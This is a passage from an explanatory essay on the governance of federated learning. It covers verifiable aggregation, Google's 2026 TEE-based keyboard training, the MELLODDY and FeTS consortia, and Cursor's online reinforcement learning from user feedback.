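Zhou's servers also never have access to the finished model, because only the clients can assemble it, so the operator cannot test or release the model without a client's help. Zhou chose this design to stop operators from selling a model without its contributors' consent. It gives the clients a power that usually belongs to the operator.

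In their survey of verification methods, *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, Zhang and Yu (2022) found that checks on either the server or the clients usually assume that the other side follows the protocol.

### A system that checks both sides

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, present a design for federations of institutions in which up to half the clients may be malicious and work together, and the server may falsify any part of its calculation. The server proves to the clients and to outside auditors that it filtered and averaged the updates correctly, without revealing any update to them. But the server itself sees every update, because the paper leaves secure aggregation out of scope.

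In each round, every client scales its update to a length of 1. It publishes commitments to the scaled update and the original length on a shared record that nobody can alter or delete, and sends the underlying numbers to the server. The server adds up the scaled updates and calculates the cosine similarity between each one and the sum. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

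Suppose four clients submit (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). The sum is (1.6, 0), and the similarities are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and −1. With a threshold of 0.75, the server accepts the first three and rejects the last. With a threshold of 0.9, it would accept only (1, 0).

The server commits to a hidden 1 for each accepted update and a hidden 0 for each rejected one. It multiplies each update by its 1 or 0 and by its original length, averages the accepted updates, and proves that it did each step correctly. Anyone checking the proof compares it with the full list of submissions, so the server cannot leave one out without being detected.

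These guarantees depend on a permanent shared record with a clear deadline for each round, and on a way to stop clients from submitting twice. They also depend on the server not helping a client pass off a wrongly scaled update. If the server might do this, clients can add their own proofs that they scaled their updates correctly.

However, the filter checks only an update's direction. The paper describes no clipping limit on the update's original length, beyond the range of numbers the proofs can handle. A malicious client might therefore still gain influence by sending a very long update in an acceptable direction.

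Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on handwritten characters, tweets and artificial data, with 20 to 50 clients, of which 10 to 40 per cent were malicious. The table gives the average loss of accuracy under six attacks, compared with ordinary federated averaging and no attack:

| Method | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FLAegis, their earlier filter, too complex to prove efficiently | 1.8 |
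| The provable filter | 2.7 |
| Median | 2.8 |
| Krum | 4.1 |

The provable filter was about as accurate as the median, and its main advantage is that outsiders can check it. Accuracy on the artificial data fell from 92 to about 80 per cent when 40 per cent of clients used one of the six attacks, a drop that is not visible in the average. None of the six planted a backdoor, so the tests do not show whether the filter would stop one.

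In their prototype, generating and checking the proofs took minutes per round and hundreds of megabytes of storage. They also estimated the time for larger federations on a more powerful computer:

| Parameters | Clients | Server's proof | Checking it | Checking clients' optional proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s | 168 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 168 s |
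| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 1,682 s |

The estimate of 147 seconds looks too low, because the time taken by the prototype's main proofs grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Even at face value, half an hour of proving per round would add up to about six weeks over the 2,000 rounds it took to train Google's first keyboard model with DP-FTRL. Hospitals training a model on medical scans could more easily accept the delay, as Lesaignoux and colleagues argue.

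The proofs also hide which updates the server rejected, even from the clients that sent them. This denies attackers feedback they could use to evade the filter. But an honest hospital with unusual patients would not learn that the server had rejected its update, so it could not object. Auditors can confirm that the server applied the published threshold, but the proofs don't give auditors or clients a say in setting it.

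### Valid updates that teach something false

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of cars reporting their speed. Prio can reject a report of 100,000 kilometres an hour if the permitted range is 0 to 200, but it cannot detect a car that reports 60 while doing 90. A length limit on a model update has the same weakness, because an update of normal length may come from false data.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much harm an attacker could do while staying within the limit. They trained one model to recognise handwritten digits and another to classify photos, with one malicious client in every round. A backdoor on common inputs, such as making the model read sevens as ones, succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Backdoors on rare inputs were more successful. One on European-style sevens reached a 50 per cent success rate after 75 rounds, and one on photos of a particular airline's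 planes did so after 500.

An attacker who only mislabelled the training data, and otherwise followed the protocol, did at least half as well on these rare inputs. This attacker could give a valid proof of its update's length in every round. Lycklama and colleagues still favour length limits, because the limits stopped attacks that succeed in a single round. In a large federation, an attacker would need to control more than 1 per cent of clients to take part as persistently as the one in their tests.

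*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that, besides an update's length, clients can prove that they carried out a training step correctly, though practical systems keep proofs simple to limit the work for clients. A client that trains on invented text can still prove that it carried out the step correctly. Zhang and Yu describe systems that record a fingerprint of each client's data on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The fingerprint can show that the client has not changed its data since, but not that the data was true.

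## Google's 2026 redesign: phones approve the program, the server trains

Checking updates is hard partly because phones compute them where nobody else can watch. In Google's newest system, phones instead upload encrypted text, and Google's servers compute the updates inside protected hardware designed to keep out even the company's own staff. Before uploading anything, each phone checks a published list of the programs that may process its text. Google was already using the system to train keyboard models when Daly and colleagues described it in September 2026.

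### A definition based on control

The redesign would not count as federated learning under the definition in the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. In that definition, each client's raw data stays in place and only updates leave, to be combined immediately.

In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues proposed defining federated learning by who controls the data instead of where it is kept. They wrote that a complete system should let clients "maintain full control over their data", over which programs may use it, and over how those programs anonymise their results. Under this definition, data can leave the phone if these controls still apply to it.

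Google made the change for practical reasons. Phones and their network connections limited models to about 10 to 20 million parameters, far fewer than modern language models have. The server also had to wait for enough phones to be ready at once.

The new definition gives clients "full control" and gives the users whose data they manage "appropriate transparency and control". On a phone, the client is software that Google writes, so a system could meet the definition and still leave the phone's owner with little say. But Daly and colleagues set more ambitious goals for users. They wanted people to be able to read a plain summary of each computation's purpose, and to choose which ones to join or let an organisation they trusted choose for them.

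### First use: finding new words

The new system depends on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are built into some modern processors. A TEE encrypts a running program's memory so that the machine's administrators cannot read it, and stops them from altering the program. It can also prove to outsiders which program is running. To do this, the chip signs a fingerprint of the program, a short number computed from the code that changes if the code changes. It signs with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.

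Google first used TEEs with Gboard to find words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes an older method that built words one letter at a time. Once the server had identified "CO" as a common beginning, a phone whose owner had typed "COVID-19" could vote for "COV". Each letter required votes from about 500,000 phones, and each phone added noise to its votes. The method worked for English and Indonesian, which have millions of Gboard users, but was less accurate for languages with fewer users.

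With TEEs, phones encrypt their candidate words and upload them. A program inside the protected hardware counts the words, adds noise to the counts and releases only the words whose counts pass a threshold. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that this method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, whereas the older method took weeks.

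The redesign also improved privacy. The old method guaranteed an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per phone per day against a server that examined individual votes, while the new one guarantees $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, per phone per week.

### The chain of trust

To train a model, Google's engineers first write a Python program for the whole training run. They put the program in an access policy, along with fingerprints of the software that will run it. A sample policy from Daly and colleagues includes a line that stops the program if its privacy loss ($\rho$) would exceed 0.58.

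Google signs the policy and publishes it in a transparency log, a public record where entries can be added but not secretly removed. An independent non-profit runs the log, according to *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the underlying design.

Logs like this usually arrange their fingerprints in a tree. The log's software fingerprints each entry, then each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains at the top. Changing any entry changes the top fingerprint, so two readers can check whether they have the same log by comparing that fingerprint. But *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that catching a dishonest log operator takes other parties, such as readers who compare what they see or independent witnesses.

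The phone gets its encryption key from a key management service, which also runs in TEEs. The service creates pairs of keys, a public key that encrypts data and a private key that decrypts it. Before using a public key, the phone checks that the service is running in a genuine TEE and that the service's software and the access policy appear in the log. It then encrypts the owner's text and binds it to the policy, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

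Google keeps the uploads in ordinary storage but cannot read them. When training begins, Google starts a TEE and asks the key service for access to the uploads. The service compares the fingerprints of the TEE's software with those in the policy and releases keys only if they match. The software then runs only the program embedded in the policy. It can share the work with other TEEs after checking their fingerprints too. Each phone therefore has to check only the key service, because the key service checks the main TEE and the main TEE checks the other TEEs.

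Training works much as it did before. For each round, the program takes a batch of uploads, computes updates from them, limits each person's contribution and adds noise to it. Google sees only the results that the program releases. The hardware doesn't ensure that those results are properly anonymised, so someone has to read the program to check.

### Replays and expiring keys

Noise protects people less if the operator can run the same program repeatedly. Averaging 100 releases of the same total, each with fresh noise, cuts the noise to a tenth. But long training runs sometimes crash, so the program needs a way to restart.

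The program therefore saves its progress in encrypted form, and the key service records which saved state belongs with the latest released result. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes during round 206. It can restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It cannot go back further, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time with different noise.

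The key service keeps this record in the same protected memory as the keys, with copies on several machines in case one fails. An operator who wiped the record to rerun a program would also destroy the keys needed to read the uploads.

The service erases each key when it expires, and after that nobody can read the uploads the key protected. If keys last 30 days and Google collects uploads for six days, the program has 24 days to finish.

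Outsiders can't verify that this happens on time, because TEEs have no reliable clock. The key service relies on the time that Google's machines report, although its own clock never runs backwards. Phones don't upload if the clock is far from the true time, which gives the operator a reason to keep it accurate (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). But Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could hold the clock back after the upload and keep the data readable for longer than promised.

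### More phones and stronger privacy

The old system drew on some phones far more than others. Training a Japanese keyboard model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. In that time, 35.5 million phones were on wi-fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. Phones were more likely to be selected if they were available often, or when few others were. When and how often people charged their phones therefore affected whether their typing shaped the model.

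With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Preparing an upload takes much less work than computing a model update, so interruptions rarely stopped a phone from uploading. Among the available phones that sent nothing before training began, most had no suitable text.

The new run also had 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions, or 19.5 million in total. The program therefore used every upload once and about one in ten a second time. In the old run, the same number of contributions came from 8.5 million phones, an average of 2.3 per phone.

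Spreading contributions out also improves privacy. The old system could not plan a phone's next contribution, because it depended on when the phone happened to be available. Now the program has all the uploads before it starts. With 11.8 million uploads for an English model and 6,500 per round, it can go through about 1,800 rounds before using any upload again. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems after 5,000 rounds:

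| English model, 5,000 rounds | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most contributions by one phone | 8 | 3 |
| Shortest gap between them, in rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Relative amount of noise needed for a $\rho$ of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system reached the same level of privacy with little more than half the noise. It could do even better if Google's servers could not see which encrypted uploads the program used in each round, because the privacy analysis for random sampling would then apply.

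Google then tested an English model from the new system against the one Gboard was already using, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The new model had a $\rho$ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old one. With $\delta$ at one in ten billion, that lowers $\varepsilon$ from about 8.3 to 4.7. People typed equally fast with both models and corrected about the same number of words. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

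The paper's abstract also reports better accuracy for the new system, but this test shows only equal performance with stronger privacy. Google has reported a stronger guarantee before, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.994 for an older model for Brazil, but that model's users had to trust Google to add the noise, whereas outsiders can now check that the program adds it.

Models trained this way have had at most 10 million parameters so far, which is no larger than phones could already handle. Daly and colleagues trained them on as few as 14 machines. They say much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines.

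### What phone owners control

The phone's software now controls which programs may read its data, as the 2024 definition requires, but the owner's role has changed less. Google writes and signs each policy, and Google's software on the phone accepts or rejects it. Anyone can read the policy, including people whose phones don't take part, but reading it doesn't let them block it. The only control Daly and colleagues mention for owners is the opt-out that already existed. Letting owners choose between programs, or have a trusted organisation choose for them, is still a goal, as it was in 2024.

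The system restricts how Google can use what phones upload. Previously, the company could have analysed the updates it received in an undisclosed way without outsiders finding out. Now it can process an upload only with programs that were in the published policy before the phone sent it.

Outsiders can check the server more thoroughly than the phone. Eichner and colleagues explain that few phones have suitable TEEs, and that the checking code has to run inside apps whose other code may be secret. Google publishes the checking code, but outsiders cannot verify that a phone is running the published version.

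The published program can also leave out important details. While the program runs, Google can supply settings, starting parameters and even a secret function for processing text. The function must handle one person's data at a time and keep nothing from one person to the next. The program then limits each person's contribution and adds noise, so the privacy guarantee holds whatever the function does.

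That guarantee limits what others can find out about a person, but not what the model learns from them. A secret function could discard every sentence written in dialect without compromising anyone's privacy, and an auditor reading the policy could not tell that dialect speakers had no influence on the model.

Cheu and colleagues describe a system for studying how people use AI tools that also leaves such details out of its policies. In one use, a language model inside a TEE sorted transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and a second program counted the topics and added noise. The access policy sets the privacy limits but omits the instruction to the language model, because the privacy guarantee does not depend on it. Readers of the policy can check how well the system protects each transcript without learning what Google wanted to know about the transcripts.

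### Weak points in the hardware

All these assurances depend on the chips. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip manufacturer is independent of Google and does not collude with it. Eichner and colleagues leave out attacks by people with physical access to the machines and attacks that exploit flaws in the processor.

A TEE can also leak information through side channels, which are clues an observer can pick up without reading the protected memory. They include how long a computation takes, how large an encrypted message is and which parts of memory a program uses. As of March 2025, Eichner and colleagues had not added specific defences against side channels to their software.

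A breach could do more harm than before, because uploads now contain the training text. Under the old system, an attacker who obtained an update had to reconstruct the text from it. Secure aggregation also protected updates with cryptography that did not depend on secure hardware.

Eichner and colleagues suggest dividing the most sensitive work between TEEs from different manufacturers in different data centres, so that an attacker would have to break several of them. Google's 2026 system for collecting statistics, described by Gascón and Raykova, already adds a layer of cryptography so that confidentiality does not depend entirely on the hardware. Adding such a layer to training would be harder, because a training program has to process each person's text, whereas the statistics system only has to compute a total.

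Even if a TEE keeps its data secret, it runs on a machine that someone else controls. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a dishonest operator could use that control to withhold some of the data meant for the TEE and to restart a program from an old saved state. By doing both, the operator could run a round twice, once with a particular client and once without, and calculate that client's update from the two results. For example, if four updates average 5 and the first three average 4, the fourth must be $4 \times 5 - 3 \times 4 = 8$.

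Wu and colleagues conclude that Google's design resists such replays but still lets an operator bias which clients are chosen. In one of their tests, a simulated operator excluded 25 clients that had photos of trucks, and the resulting model was poor at recognising trucks.

That assessment covered the 2024 design, but the weakness probably remains in the 2026 system, because ordinary servers still deliver the encrypted uploads to the TEE. Google could leave out uploads that arrived on certain days, although it could not pick out dialect speakers by reading their text.

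Wu and colleagues propose a fix that uses several servers, each with its own TEE, and a shared record that nobody can roll back. Each server reports which clients' updates it has, and the server leading the round must collect any it is missing. With five servers, the leader needs confirmation from three before it can combine the updates. If no more than two servers are dishonest, at least one of those three is honest and will have passed on every update it received. In a test on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 clients, the system was about as fast as a single TEE. But the servers would need independent operators, because a company that ran all five could make them withhold the same clients' updates.

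### Who gained and lost write authority

The redesign affects most of the seven powers over a model:

| Power | Old phone system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Google | Google, which must publish the main program |
| Admitting contributors | Google's server invites some of the available phones | Google sets the conditions and the closing date for uploads |
| Proposing a change | The phone computes an update | The phone supplies text, and a TEE computes the update |
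| Inspecting it | Google's server, unless secure aggregation hides the update | Software inside the TEE, but no person |
| Combining or rejecting it | Google's server | The published program, which Google writes |
| Releasing the result | Google | Google |
| Refusing or reversing it | Owners can opt out of future rounds, and Google can withdraw a model | Owners can opt out of future uploads, and Google can withdraw a model |

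Phones no longer compute model updates and send them to the server. Honest owners lose little by this, because they never wrote or saw their updates. Someone with a tampered phone loses more, because they can no longer write a harmful update directly or skip the clipping, though they can still upload false text.

Moving the computation into a TEE also eases the conflict between privacy and robustness that secure aggregation created. Wu and colleagues point out that a TEE can apply a robust aggregation rule to individual updates without revealing them to the operator. Such a rule would still not reliably distinguish updates that reflect a dialect from updates that are part of an attack.

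Fake phones also remain a problem. The program adds its noise inside the TEE, so a real person keeps their privacy even if every other upload is fake. But a large number of fake uploads can still change what the model learns despite the noise, and the operator is well placed to send them.

Owners also have less opportunity to change their minds. In the old system, each phone joined one round at a time, so opting out halfway through training kept it out of the remaining rounds. Now, if an owner opts out after uploading, training may continue with their text until the key expires. Eichner and colleagues left remote deletion for future work, partly because the key service would need a way to confirm that a deletion request came from the phone that had sent the data.

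On the other hand, the new system spreads influence more evenly. More than twice as many phones helped train the Japanese model, and their owners' charging habits mattered less. But this came from better scheduling, and it gave the owners no say in what the model was for.

The design could give someone outside Google a veto. Eichner and colleagues explain that phones could refuse any policy that an independent auditor has not also signed, although the production system did not require the auditor's signature as of March 2025. The auditor could reject a program on behalf of millions of phone owners, who have no practical way to do so together. If owners could choose their auditor, they would have the delegated control that Daly and colleagues proposed in 2024. Google would still decide which programs to propose and which of the resulting models to release.

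## Consortia of hospitals, drug companies and banks

A hospital or drug company that joins a federation can already do for itself much of what an independent auditor might one day do for phone owners. It has lawyers to negotiate terms, engineers to read the code, and data that the other members want. Before training starts, the members must agree on who runs the server, who may join, who owns the model and what happens when someone leaves.

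### Choosing who runs the server

Barbereau and colleagues developed a framework for these decisions after a workshop at a power-systems conference in Budapest in 2024. In all, they consulted 15 experts from health, finance and energy. The framework has three layers, which members consider in this order:

| Layer | Question |
|---|---|
| Data market | Do the organisations that hold the data work together or compete? |
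| Infrastructure | Does a central server combine the updates, or do clients exchange them directly? |
| Ownership | Does one party own the model, or do the members share the rights and the benefits? |

The answers indicate a type of organisation, which Barbereau and colleagues call an archetype. They match consortia with shared ownership to collaborative markets, and in-house systems such as Google's to competitive markets. They also expect joint ventures that sell the finished model, and federations run by an outside body. For example, a financial regulator could run the server for banks that want to detect fraud together, since it has no commercial interest in the model. This arrangement is still a proposal, and they describe federated learning outside health care as underdeveloped.

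The framework is more useful as a checklist than for making predictions. It associates consortia with collaborative markets and decentralised infrastructure, but the largest drug-company consortium consisted of direct competitors and used a central server.

Barbereau and colleagues also observe that whoever starts a federation usually controls it, because the founder largely decides how to govern it and what the members owe one another. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes an example, a platform called TuneLab through which the drug company Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models and in return trains those models on their data. Although these companies have lawyers, the arrangement is more like Google's keyboard than a consortium of equals.

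### MELLODDY: a model with private parts

In MELLODDY, a three-year European project, ten drug companies trained models together without showing one another their data. The companies were Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined data included more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. Most of the data was unpatented and therefore a trade secret.

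The models predict how a molecule will behave in laboratory tests, called assays. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, explain how the companies divided each model into a shared trunk and private heads:

$$h=\sigma(W_0x),\qquad \hat{y}_n=W_nh$$

Here $x$ is a list of the molecule's structural features. The trunk's parameters, $W_0$, and a simple function, $\sigma$, turn it into a shorter description, $h$. Company $n$'s model head, $W_n$, uses that description to make predictions for the company's own assays. In each round, the companies combined their changes to $W_0$, but each company alone changed its own $W_n$. Each company therefore had full write authority over its head and shared write authority over the trunk. Each company also kept the names of its assays private, so rivals could not see which diseases it was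 working on.

The companies used a form of secure aggregation that hid even the sum from the server. In the earlier three-client example, the server computes a total of 17. If each client also adds a secret number they all share, say 30, the total becomes 107, which wraps around to 7. The clients then subtract 90 and wrap around again to recover 17.

Two software companies ran the shared machines, and one of them, Owkin, managed the server that combined the updates. Each drug company kept its data in its own cloud account, which only its own staff could enter. An outside firm audited the whole platform, the companies' security experts reviewed the findings and the code, and all the partners signed off. After that, at least three drug companies had to review every code change for security problems before it went live, so Owkin could not change the software on its own.

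The improvements were small. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the shared models typically closed 4 per cent of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2 per cent at estimating how active they were. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, gives the companies' own classification scores as 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. For a model that scores 0.7, closing 4 per cent of the gap raises the score to 0.712. Gains were larger for assays of drug safety and of how the body processes a drug. All ten companies said they planned to use the models.

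For each assay, a company could also compare its own models with the jointly trained ones and keep whichever did best.

### Why leaving alone is risky

Oldenhof and colleagues found that an attacker who saw one company's update could tell with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's training data. Secure aggregation prevents this, but every member still sees the combined update and can use it to learn that some company has tested a compound, though not which one.

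That protection depends on all ten companies taking part in every round. If the attack detects a compound while there are ten members but not after one leaves, the compound probably belonged to the company that left. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. A company that wanted to leave in protest would then need at least one other to go with it, so the rule that protects members' secrets would also weaken their strongest threat, which is to leave.

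The project also relied on its members not to poison the trunk with false data. Oldenhof and colleagues assumed that no company would, because doing so would damage its own model more than anyone else's. This is plausible for a company that wants a good model, but less so for one that would accept a worse model to harm its rivals.

### FeTS: a model released to everyone

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS), led by the University of Pennsylvania, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and usually fatal brain tumour, on medical scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports using scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Sixteen sites contributed only through an existing public dataset and six only tested the result, so 49 took part in the training as members.

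Pati and colleagues compared the model with one trained only on the public data. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with an expert's. If the two outlines enclose areas of the same size and 80 per cent of each area lies inside the other, the score is 0.8.

| Region | Public model's score at members' sites | Improvement at members' sites | Improvement at the six test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
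| Actively growing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core, relevant to surgery | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour, relevant to radiotherapy | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

The paper's abstract gives 23 per cent for the whole tumour, but the detailed results give 16.

The organisers chose the task, wrote the rules for labelling scans and supplied the software. Each hospital's ethics board had to approve its participation, and its security team could read the source code and question the organisers. A server at the university averaged the hospitals' updates inside a trusted execution environment, which kept each one confidential. Pati and colleagues considered this enough because the members already trusted one another, partly through personal contact.

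A consortium could end up training on bad data even when it knew its members. One hospital, Site 48, had labelled some of its 46 cases wrongly, and the organisers identified the errors only after training, when they investigated the model's low scores there. The shared model kept improving despite the errors, but nobody knows how much better it would have been without them.

The organisers then published the model and its code. This was generous to hospitals that could not take part, but a member that later regrets contributing cannot recall the model.

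The two projects divided the seven powers differently:

| Power | MELLODDY | FeTS |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | The consortium chose the overall aim, and each company chose its own assays | The organisers |
| Admitting contributors | A fixed group of ten companies | The organisers, with each hospital's ethics board able to refuse |
| Proposing a change | Each company | Each hospital |
| Inspecting it | Nobody | Software in a trusted execution environment |
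| Combining or rejecting it | Owkin's server, running code the companies had approved | The university's server |
| Releasing the result | Each company, for its own use | The organisers, to the public |
| Refusing or reversing it | Each company could keep its own model for any assay | Hospitals could decline to use the model but not recall it |

### What members now put in writing

MELLODDY and FeTS worked out many of their rules as they went, but governments have since begun to publish standard advice. The *Federated Learning Deployment Guide* (2026) from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, covers federations of organisations and accompanies a guide by the country's privacy regulator.

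GovTech's chapter *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* lists decisions that may need a formal signature, including approving the use, admitting a member, choosing privacy protections, releasing the model and accepting any remaining risk. The members' agreement should cover what members may use the model for, who can see it and who owns it. It should also set out how to suspend a member, how a member can leave and how to treat a member that sends poor or minimal updates.

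GovTech's *From Simulation to Cross-Silo Cloud Deployment* also separates roles. A "model owner" defines the task and the conditions for release, while someone at each member organisation must approve the use of its data. A hospital can therefore veto the use of its own scans but not the whole project.

GovTech's *Privacy and Security Controls* recommends logging at least who took part in each run, who dropped out, when each round began and ended, which settings and privacy protections were used, and where the operator saved the models. GovTech's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* adds accuracy results for each member, which could show a hospital that a model works badly for its own patients even though it does well on average. Operators should also keep an earlier version of the model so they can return to it.

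When a member leaves, the operator revokes the digital certificate that lets its machines connect. GovTech also advises repeating the onboarding checks whenever the membership changes, and revising the agreement if necessary. These steps stop the departing member from contributing further but do not remove what the model has already learned from that member. GovTech advises members to agree on who owns the model and what happens on exit, but it leaves the terms to them, so a weak member could still sign a bad contract.

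### How much a member's exit is worth

A hospital's departure matters less as a federation grows. Barbereau and colleagues point out that each new member adds less accuracy than the last, and that early members may think later ones deserve a smaller reward. In FeTS, a preliminary model trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites did about as well on a set of outside cases as the final model, which was trained on more than twice as many. Any one of the later hospitals could probably have left without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy.

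The largest members had a different kind of leverage because they could manage without the others. Pati and colleagues had each of the four biggest sites improve the public model using only its own scans, then averaged the four models' predictions. These predictions were not significantly worse than those of the model from the whole federation. Four large cancer centres could have formed a smaller group, an option that a hospital with 46 cases did not have.

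Even a small hospital has more influence than a phone owner, who can only opt out. This is mainly because the hospital can bargain before it joins. It can refuse to connect until its security team is satisfied, ask for changes to the contract and complain to organisers who know its name.

### Could someone bargain for phone owners?

A union, a trust or another chosen organisation could in principle negotiate for many phone owners at once. Shteyn, Kollnig and Inverarity (2023) suggest in *Federated learning*, a report for the British non-profit Open Data Institute, that regulators or charities could bring data holders together for public purposes. They have organisations in mind, not individuals, but they share the worry that if only a few large companies can afford federated learning, those companies may set the rules for everyone else.

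In *Guidance to Data Collaboration Arrangement Involving Common Data Intermediary*, Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, describes an intermediary that handles several organisations' data under contract. The intermediary keeps its lighter legal duties only if it processes the data solely for those organisations' purposes. A representative of phone owners could accept a similar duty to its members.

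A representative's main threat would be a boycott, which would have to be very large to work. Google's new system used each Japanese upload about 1.1 times on average, and losing 1 per cent of the phones would barely have changed that. If half had stayed out, the average would have risen to 2.2, still below the old system's 2.3 contributions per phone. A representative would have a better chance in a small language community.

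Secure aggregation would also make it harder to negotiate a price. Oldenhof and colleagues note that hiding individual updates makes it difficult to measure how much each member contributed, which matters if the members want to divide the proceeds. A union would likewise struggle to prove how much its members had improved the model. It would also form after the operator had designed the system, and so face the founder's advantage that Barbereau and colleagues describe.

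Representatives also have their own interests. Hospitals in FeTS effectively acted for the patients whose scans they used. The patients had consented to the use of their data, but the hospitals dealt with the organisers, and patients had no vote on the terms. An elected union might be more accountable, but it would still have to choose between members who wanted different things from the model, such as speakers of a dialect and everyone else.

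A right to approve programs would probably help phone owners more than the threat of a boycott. MELLODDY's companies could stop a change to the code without leaving, because the change needed their review first. A representative of phone owners could have a similar veto if it served as the independent auditor in Google's new system. It would need engineers able to review the code, and money to pay them. Google would also have to make the auditor's signature compulsory, which it has little reason to do unless the law requires it or users demand it.

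## Assistants retrained on users' reactions: Composer and GPT-4o

A drug company knows what it will contribute to a federation and can bargain before joining. People who use a commercial AI assistant may help change its model just by reacting to its answers. The company behind the assistant doesn't need a federation to learn from them, because their conversations already pass through its servers.

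Assistants do not usually learn during a conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers normally freeze a model's weights at release, so praising an answer does not alter them. An assistant that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. The weights change when the company trains a new version. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both described how users' reactions fed into that retraining.

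### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The user presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a lot of feedback. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* explains how Cursor used this feedback for reinforcement learning (RL). RL gives each of the model's actions a score, called a reward, and makes actions with high rewards more likely.

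Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25. The model therefore learns to stay silent when acceptance is unlikely. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

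To train the model, Cursor relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the model gave to that action, and $R$ is the reward. $\nabla$ means the direction in which to change the parameters to increase a quantity fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many users' requests. Each reaction pushes the model towards or away from the suggestion that caused it, but Cursor decides how much each reaction counts. With the rewards above, one acceptance pushes as hard as three rejections of the same suggestion in the same code.

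The formula works only with reactions to the current version of the model, so after every training step Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions to it, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor's users therefore work with the intermediate versions, unlike users of Google's keyboard.

The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The number of accepted suggestions for the same amount of coding therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from showing people fewer suggestions they didn't want.

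Users can also send a signal by doing nothing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source re-creation of Cursor's method. It records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds or edits something else, so someone who stops to answer the phone counts as rejecting the suggestion. Jackson and colleagues do not give Cursor's own rule.

### A new Composer every five hours

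Composer, Cursor's model for longer jobs, reads files, runs commands and rewrites code on a user's instructions. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes further training on live use. They argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, so training with real users avoids errors that simulated users would introduce.

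Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from people's interactions with the current version.
2. Its software turns people's reactions into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions, meaning tasks that it does worse than before. The tests include CursorBench, the company's own set of software engineering problems.
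5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version through Auto, a setting that picks a model for the user.

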